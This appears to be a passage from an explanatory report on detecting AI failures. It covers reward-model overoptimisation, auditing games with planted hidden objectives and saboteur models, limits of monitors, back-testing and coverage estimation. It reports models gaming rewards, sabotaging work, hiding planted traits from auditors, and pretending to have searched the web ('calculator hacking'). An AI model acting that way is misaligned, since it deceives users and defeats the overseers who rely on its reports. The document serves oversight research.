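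Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found less damage. They trained small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people or a stronger judge would prefer. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in reward was not matched by a gain in a stronger measure of quality, but that measure levelled off instead of falling substantially. The team attributes this to a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, quality fell more.

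Neither reward model checked facts, and the side effects depended on what each one favoured. One gave high scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent laws, novels or companies in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 83 to 95 per cent before. The other favoured signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up, and models trained on it left 67 and 98 per cent of neutral factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent.

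Sycophancy hardly changed, and the reward models neither penalised nor rewarded it. This is evidence against the strongest version of the fourth view. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, all attributes share one budget, so reducing an unmeasured attribute always allows a measured one to increase. In a real model, some unmeasured variables may have little effect on the reward, so training would do little to push them in either direction. An operator who suspects a particular side effect could test for it by scoring pairs of answers that differ mainly in that respect with the reward model.

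An inaccurate proxy does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that exceeds the true reward by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest scorer does no harm. The harm depends on which answers have the largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites a finding that the effect of very strong optimisation depends critically on how often there are extreme gaps between the proxy and the goal. If undeserved top scores are more common than deserved ones, the answers with the very highest scores will mostly be bad.

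### Watching an indicator and optimising for it

The pressure an indicator exerts depends on how people use it. Suppose the shop charts the rate of false assurances, and engineers look for causes when it rises. They aren't choosing versions of the assistant by their scores, so the chart should remain about as informative as it was at first. If the engineers instead keep whichever changes lower the rate, some pressure builds up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, in which repeated testing and tuning let a benchmark influence a model's development even if nobody trains on its questions.

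Using an indicator to choose which version to release creates more optimisation pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats a minimum score as a form of selection. Suppose the shop tests ten versions of its assistant and releases the one with the highest score. True quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds a random error of the same size. On average, the winner will score about 4.4 points above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 2.2 points above the mean. That is still better than the shop would get by choosing at random.

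This is the first of four ways Manheim and Garrabrant think optimisation can separate a measure from a goal. The examples apply them to the shop.

| Goodhart effect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors | The best of ten versions is partly lucky |
| Extremal | A relationship that held in the normal range breaks down at extreme values | A little warmth helps customers, but the warmest version flatters them |
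| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the goal | The shop offers a discount for good ratings |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals responds to the measure | A supplier tunes its model to the shop's acceptance test |

The effects need different remedies. A longer test reduces the regressional effect because it has less random error, but it does nothing about a discount for good ratings.

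Training on a measure is usually more damaging than using it as a final check. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains this with a man looking for a French speaker. If he asks strangers to translate a phrase, the first person who can do it probably speaks French. If he instead puts up a poster offering £1 million to anyone who can say a particular French phrase, people who don't speak French will look up the phrase.

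Suppose half of the shop's candidate versions are honest, and a test passes 90 per cent of the honest ones and 30 per cent of the others. A version that passes has a 75 per cent chance of being honest. If the shop trains every version until it passes, without making any more of them honest, that chance falls back to 50 per cent. Careless use of a final check can do nearly as much harm. If the engineers allow each version up to five attempts at the test, and the results vary independently, 83 per cent of the dishonest versions will pass at least once. The chance that a version with a pass is honest then drops to about 55 per cent.

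A final check also helps little if aligned models are rare and the check is weak. In the same post's example, only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. A model that passes then has only about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedy is to change the proxy as the state of the world changes. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the change in utility relative to the change in cost when the attribute moves slightly:

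sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

Suppose the proxy can include J attributes, and at regular intervals the designer builds a new proxy from the J most sensitive attributes. If the system wastes no resources, there is a region around the current state where any change that raises this proxy also raises utility. If the system also moves slowly enough to stay in such a region until the next update, utility keeps rising until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

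In Neth's example, the optimiser reached (4, 2) by maximising happiness. At that point, giving up a little happiness gains four times as much beauty, so beauty is four times as sensitive and the designer should switch the proxy to it. Trading happiness for beauty then raises true value until both reach 3.32. If the designer forgets to intervene there, the optimiser continues to (0, 4.25), which is no better than where the first proxy would have led. The designer therefore has to update the proxy fast enough to keep up with the optimiser.

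Without the requirement that the system waste nothing, it might destroy a huge amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that leaves every attribute outside the current proxy unchanged. Repeatedly updating a proxy made of the most and least sensitive attributes then leads to the best possible state. The penalty in Wang and colleagues' experiments is a crude way to limit such side effects, because it discourages all changes in behaviour, wanted or not.

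Neth objects that this remedy requires the designer to find the most sensitive attributes, which means being able to measure all of them and knowing how much each contributes to true value. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth proposes instead to stop optimising when true value starts to fall, then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling. In the example that started at (2, 2), it would have saved a value of 6. But people may notice a decline late or misread its cause. For example, the shop might abandon a good proxy because a courier strike had annoyed its customers.

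Experiments suggest that updates help, though not for long. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new feedback from an expert model corrected the reward model each time. But when the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, training overoptimised the corrected version within 200 steps in every round. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was much more robust. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

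### Keeping some measures out of training

Yang and colleagues' stronger judge shows the value of a measure that has no influence on training. Without it, the team would have seen only a rising score and missed that they could have stopped the medical run near step 240, before the answers got worse.

Using the judge this way would itself be a mild form of selection. A 600-step run tested every 20 steps has 30 scores, and the highest is likely to be partly luck. The shop could use one held-back measure to decide when to stop and another to estimate how good the chosen version is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping a private test set and regularly refreshing benchmarks with new examples.

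A held-back measure adds little if it misses the same cases as the measure used in training. The engineers could check for this by training a test version of the system against one measure and seeing how much worse the others become at finding the remaining errors.

If the shop holds a measure back, it can't use that measure to improve the assistant during training. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about the French speaker, argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others are more useful held back, and that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. The shop might sensibly train on cheap grades and hold back its employee's checks against the current refund policy, since there are too few of those checks to train on and they are harder to replace.

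### Rotating measures and random audits

Varying which measures count also weakens the pressure on each one. Yang and colleagues' method, rubric dropout, ignores a random selection of the criteria, usually 30 to 50 per cent, at each training step. A model that has learned to earn easy credit from one criterion, for example by opening every answer with a tidy summary, can no longer rely on that credit at every step.

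On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with 30 per cent dropout and 16.4 with 50 per cent. On medical questions the benefit was smaller, at most 3 points, and the smallest model gained nothing from 50 per cent dropout. Rotation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. One likely reason is that the model is still scored on the whole list on average, so a shortcut that satisfies many criteria is still rewarded. Rotation also can't prevent a decline in a quality that no criterion covers.

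Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which removes the whole requirement half the time. This improved the stronger judge's scores further.

Wang and colleagues tested random audits instead. In a small share of cases, they replaced the reward with the stronger measure of quality and imposed a fine if the original reward had been much too high. They kept the expected fine constant, so rarer audits carried larger fines. They then measured how often other language models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

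| Method | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6 per cent |
| Audits of 2 per cent of answers, large fines | 67.2 per cent |
| Audits of 20 per cent of answers, small fines | 71.4 per cent |
| Penalty for long answers | 60.4 per cent |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4 per cent |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare ones with large fines, partly because a few huge fines made training erratic. The two common fixes at the bottom did worse than no fix. Auditing only suspicious answers reached 73.1 per cent, but random audits achieved about as much per audit, and the number of random audits stayed fixed. Weak evidence also suggested that models learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit.

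The audits used the stronger measure in training, so Wang and colleagues no longer treated it as a neutral test and had other models judge the result. If the shop used its employee's checks as audits in training, it would likewise need separate checks to find out whether the assistant had improved.

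## How to check whether a set of indicators covers the risks

*Coverage* is the share of relevant risks that would change at least one indicator early enough for someone to act. Suppose the shop's engineers have listed 20 risks, and their indicators would catch 18 of them, or 90 per cent. If there are another 20 relevant risks that nobody listed, and the indicators would miss them all, coverage is only 45 per cent.

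The four views differ on how much anyone can learn about the second figure. Someone who starts from hazards can at least measure the first, and can extend the list after every surprise. Supporters of broad statistics answer that unlisted hazards are especially dangerous because nobody has prepared for them. Supporters of internal measurement can test a probe on models with a planted trait, but only for traits they thought to plant. On the fourth view, even a correct figure goes out of date, because training against the indicators selects for whatever they miss.

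No check directly measures how well the indicators cover all the risks. Some test the indicators against an assumed list of risks, and others give evidence of how much that list leaves out.

### Sorting measures by risk

The easiest check is to take a published list of risks and ask which existing measures are relevant to each one. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Code lists 13 capabilities to evaluate, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate.

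The team chose five benchmarks from those that five large developers report in their public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total. The team used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which of the 22 categories each question tests. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand to check the model's labels. Agreement between the model and the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 would be perfect.

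| Category in the Code | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6 per cent |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2 per cent |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2 per cent |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02 per cent |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004 per cent |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002 per cent |
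| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 | 0 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one question can count towards several categories.

These counts show where benchmark designers put their effort, but not how well a benchmark would detect a problem. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge test, where a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacked the information. Of the 844 questions that the team linked to loss of control over AI, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories.

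The low counts also depend partly on which benchmarks the team chose. The team's survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic report results on SecureBio, a set of tests on biological risks, but SecureBio is not among the six. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests, often confidential ones, from outside organisations. So the study supports the narrow conclusion that these six benchmarks are not enough to show compliance with the Code.

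The team argues that the finding of zero questions in some categories would hold even if a fair number of questions were misclassified. That is plausible, since nobody designed these benchmarks to test for things like collusion between AI systems. The experts' check can't confirm it, though. A category with no questions among nearly 195,000 is unlikely to appear in a sample of 597, so the check provides little evidence about whether Gemini would recognise such a question.

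The shop can sort its own indicators in the same way, which amounts to filling in the grid of hazards and indicators by judgment. Sorting will reveal any listed hazard that has no indicator, but not hazards missing from the list. Each 1 in the grid remains an assumption that the indicator would detect that hazard.

### Planting faults

One way to test those assumptions is to cause the hazard deliberately and see whether anyone notices. The shop could give last year's refund policy to a copy of its assistant, run a week of old questions through that copy, and see which indicators leave their normal range. The staff who watch the indicators should not know which weeks contain a fault.

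AI researchers call a test of this kind an *auditing game*. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and seeing only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough.

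Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 different instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32.

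The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. The other two looked no worse than the harmless models in its summary reports and average scores. Individual conversations contained clear evidence, including explicit statements of intent to sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An operator who plants faults should therefore test the whole monitoring process, including whoever reads the dashboard.

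Human games are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a bias against AI regulation, in four models, for a total of 56 models. The four models differed in how the researchers planted the behaviour and trained the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. The table gives the share of runs in which one of the guesses was right.

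| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 per cent |
| Chat, and having the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0 per cent |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages in many varied conversations | 53.2 per cent |
| Chat, and choosing the first words of the model's replies to many varied prompts | 51.6 per cent |
| Chat, and transcripts from a standard auditing agent, Petri | 30.9 per cent |
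| Chat, and replies altered by pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 per cent |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Five tools that do use internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the strongest training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse. This is only partial evidence against the third view, since a more capable agent might use the same readings better. The agent sometimes misread the evidence it had. In one case, summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

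Every model in this benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. An operator should mix in clean copies, as Treutlein and colleagues did. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a careful way to do this for medical models. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only query a model through a calculator tool. The researchers added the flaw inside that tool, so a flawed model answered in the same form as its clean version.

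The planted fault also has to show up in the model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who reports nothing unusual about one of the other six has not necessarily made a mistake.

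### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the shop plants 60 different faults and its indicators catch all of them. If p is the true miss rate for faults of this kind, the chance of 60 catches in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 0.049.

The engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. When no faults are missed, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 faults without a miss. At the same confidence level, catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a miss rate as high as 63 per cent by the exact calculation.

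The calculation treats the planted faults as a random sample of the faults that matter, which they never are. Testing 60 copies of the assistant with the same outdated refund policy is closer to running one trial than 60. The method of planting faults also makes a large difference to how often they are found. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted by a short, narrow course of training may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own.

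### Replaying past incidents

Past incidents are at least realistic. In a *back-test*, the operator runs the records of old incidents through today's indicators and notes when each indicator would first have raised an alarm. The example below is invented. In it, the shop also has the nightly script that compares copies of the refund policy, and an employee who checks 100 replies a week against all the shop's policies. A dash means that the indicator would not have raised an alarm.

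| Past incident | Customer ratings | Response time | Offensive-language filter | Nightly script | Weekly check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow replies after an update | Day 3 | Day 1 | – | – | – |
| Rude replies | Day 4 | – | Day 1 | – | – |
| Outdated refund rule | – | – | – | Day 1 | Day 7 |
| False assurances about the guarantee | – | – | – | – | Day 7 |
| Replies in the wrong language | Day 2 | – | – | – | – |

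The engineers can then remove one indicator at a time and see what they would have missed. Without the ratings, they would have missed the replies in the wrong language, and without the weekly check, the false assurances. Removing any one of the other three indicators loses no incident but delays an alarm. For the nightly script the delay is six days, which might be reason enough to keep it.

Removing indicators one at a time can make a pair look less important than it is. The script and the weekly check both catch the outdated refund rule, so the shop can still detect it after losing either one, but not after losing both. If both depend on the same copy of the policy, one mistake could disable them together. Repeating the test with pairs removed is worthwhile, at least for indicators that share a data source.

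A back-test overstates coverage if it includes indicators that were added because of the incidents being tested. Anthropic's test for unexpected characters would catch the bug that put Thai words into English answers, since that bug is the reason the test exists. A fairer back-test uses only the indicators that were in place before each incident. If the shop introduced the script and the weekly check because of the refund rule, and the false assurances came later, its indicators caught only four of the five incidents at the time. Missing records can also limit a back-test. A shop that deletes conversations after 30 days to protect customers' privacy can check last year's response times but not its assistant's answers.

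OpenAI has back-tested a way of finding new problems before a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT users' conversations with an earlier model and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the new replies for misbehaviour. The team knew of only one significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the period, "calculator hacking", which began with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The audit would have found this before release, but the team calls the result limited evidence because it covers a single behaviour, and a fairly common one.

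The team also used the replayed conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 known ways, and compared the forecasts with what happened. It did the same retrospectively for earlier GPT-5 releases. Across these releases, there were 13 cases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the team could compare the replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was a mismatch between the replay's technical set-up and the real product. A shop that replays questions without connecting the assistant to its order system could make a similar mistake.

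One step of their procedure tests the list of risks as well as the measurements. Before the release, the team fixes the list of misbehaviours it will track. After the release, it audits real conversations for any important kind of misbehaviour missing from the list. It found none for GPT-5.4, but the audit excluded conversations with attached files, conversations from business customers and programming work in Codex, so the result doesn't apply to those.

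A back-test also can't include an incident that nobody noticed, such as a false assurance that a customer still believes.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Two statistical methods use the pattern of what people have found to estimate what they haven't. The first, known as *Good–Turing*, estimates how often something new will turn up:

chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all incidents.

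If the shop has recorded 200 incidents, and 30 of them are each the only one of its type, the estimate is 30 / 200 = 15 per cent. Each of those 30 would have been a new type to someone who had seen the other 199 incidents, whereas each of the remaining 170 shares its type with at least one other incident.

This argument uses 199 earlier incidents, not 200, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. For that reason, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend it as a cautious figure for software developers deciding whether to release a program. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3 per cent and the true figure was 27.7 per cent. But the estimate reached or exceeded the true figure in only 53 per cent of samples, so a developer with a single sample could easily get an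 estimate that is too low.

The error can be large with only 200 incidents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds whatever the mix of types. For 200 incidents and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 51 per cent. This bound covers the worst case. If, say, 15 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a narrower range of about 8 to 22 per cent. Reducing the bound to 5 points would take more than 10,000 incidents.

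If one faulty update leads to 40 complaints, the shop should count them as one incident. Counting them as 40 would make a fault that has struck only once look common, and the estimate would come out too low. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* reports errors when applying Good–Turing to text and suggests a similar possible cause, that words come in clumps. The shop should still count separate outbreaks of the same type separately. If it kept only one entry per type, every type would appear only once and the estimate would be 100 per cent.

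The types are a matter of judgment. If the engineers combined the 30 single incidents into 15 broader types of two incidents each, the estimate would fall to zero without any change in the risk. They should decide how to sort incidents before looking at the estimate.

The 15 per cent is a share of incidents, not of customers. If 100 in every 100,000 customers have a recorded problem, about 15 of them will have one of a new type. These figures leave out types of problem that nobody reports.

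The second method, *capture–recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Two teams search the assistant for failures independently. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the counts it needs, which are the failures found only by the first team, only by the second and by both. Suppose the first team finds 40 types, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's types. If it finds half of all types, its 30 are half of the total:

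estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 types, so about 10 remain.

That number is too low if the teams search alike. Suppose there are 100 types of failure, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each team finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, or 45 in all. About 32 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 63, which would leave about five still to find, when the true number is about 42. This happens when the same failures are hard for both teams, even if neither copied from the other.

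The estimate can also be too high. If the teams in the first example describe five shared failures so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap drops to 15 and the estimated total rises to 80.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for defects of unequal difficulty and testers of unequal skill. Using more teams also helps. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), suitable estimates require at least four inspectors.

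A joint exercise shows how AI companies could collect such data. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, partly because companies that work separately can develop blind spots. Comparing OpenAI's findings about a Claude model with Anthropic's own would give the overlap that the formula needs. However, the two companies have similar backgrounds and methods, so the estimate would probably be too low.

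Good–Turing is usually more relevant to a decision about release. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, ten faults in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen, and a count of faults doesn't reflect the difference. Neither method accounts for severity, so one undiscovered fault that leaks every customer's address counts no more than a spelling mistake.

### Searching without a list

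If an estimate puts the number of missing types at ten, people or software still have to find out what they are by looking at the system without a fixed set of questions.

Automated agents can hold far more test conversations than people can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that Anthropic developed for its assessment of Claude 4. The agent runs hundreds of probing conversations at once, and it found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. In Claude 4, it found what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, a tendency for some long conversations to drift into spiritual themes. A list of hazards would probably not have included this tendency.

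The starting point of such a search can affect what it finds. Petri's standard starting instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, and its transcripts affected what the AuditBench agent looked for. With the transcripts, the agent recognised in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. This behaviour is close to the shop's own problem. But the agent recognised an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise found that the context an automated auditor is given can affect what it elicits. Two searches with different starting points are therefore more useful than one search that is twice as long.

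Comparing two versions of a model narrows the search to what has changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two methods. One uses a language model to look for differences between the two models' behaviour, and the other uses features extracted from internal activations. They did about equally well, and the language-model method usually found more abstract differences. The shop could use that method without access to its supplier's model weights. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) recommends comparison as a supplement to the standard tests of a new model.

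*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions two models for up to ten rounds. The agent must then either give specific evidence of a difference or report that it found none, which makes it less likely to present noise as a finding. Across several pairs of models, its 50 runs from different starting points produced differences that held up in spot checks.

Comparing a new model with older ones can reveal faults that other checks miss. According to Willison (2026), a developer working on a programming tool called Pi noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when they asked the tool to edit a file, which none of the older models did. The edit itself was usually correct, and after a rejection the tool asked the model to try again, so a test that scores only the finished program could easily miss the problem. A developer who looked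 only at the newest model might take it for ordinary sloppiness. However, comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

Staff can search what customers actually do by clustering conversation logs. Software writes a short summary of each conversation, groups similar summaries and names each group for staff to read. Anthropic's Clio, mentioned earlier in connection with privacy, works roughly this way. At the shop, a growing group called "customer asks for confirmation that the guarantee covers damage" might lead an engineer to read some of the answers and find the false assurances. The group would help less if the summaries recorded only the topic and not the assistant's reply. And if the tool hides groups of fewer than 50 customers for privacy, a fault that has affected 20 will not appear.

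A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that rare failures are absent. If an audit of 100,000 conversations finds no cases of a behaviour, the behaviour could still occur in up to 0.003 per cent of conversations (by the rule of three, 3 divided by the number of conversations), even if the audit detects every case. If it detects only half of them, the limit is 0.006 per cent.

### Combining the checks

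| Check | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting measures by risk | The indicators, against a given list | Whether an indicator would really react |
| Planted faults | The indicators and the people who read them, against chosen faults | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Back-testing | The indicators, against known incidents; also the list, if the operator asks whether each incident was on it beforehand | Incidents nobody noticed |
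| Good–Turing | The list, by estimating how often a new type will appear | Types nobody reports |
| Capture–recapture | The list, by estimating how many types are missing | Types that are hard for every team |
| Open-ended search | The list, by adding to it | How much is still missing |

An operator the size of the shop could combine them as follows:

1. Write down the list of hazards with a date, and sort the indicators by hazard. Deal with the empty rows first, beginning with the worst hazards.
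2. For each serious hazard, plant several different faults in a copy of the system, some of them mild. Add clean copies, and don't tell the staff who watch the indicators which are which. Record the misses, the false alarms and the delay before each alarm.
3. Back-test the indicators on past incidents, using only those that existed at the time. Then use the current set and remove indicators singly and in pairs.
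4. Have two teams search for new failures without consulting each other. One could compare the new version with the old, while the other reads a random sample of conversations. Match their findings and treat the capture–recapture estimate as a minimum.
5. Add everything they found to the list, and return to the first step for the new entries.
6. Keep a record of incidents by type, counting each outbreak once, and calculate the Good–Turing estimate every few months. If it stays near 15 per cent, put more effort into searching than into better indicators for hazards already on the list.
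7. Repeat the tests after every major update, with new planted faults. The engineers will have adjusted the indicators to catch the old ones.
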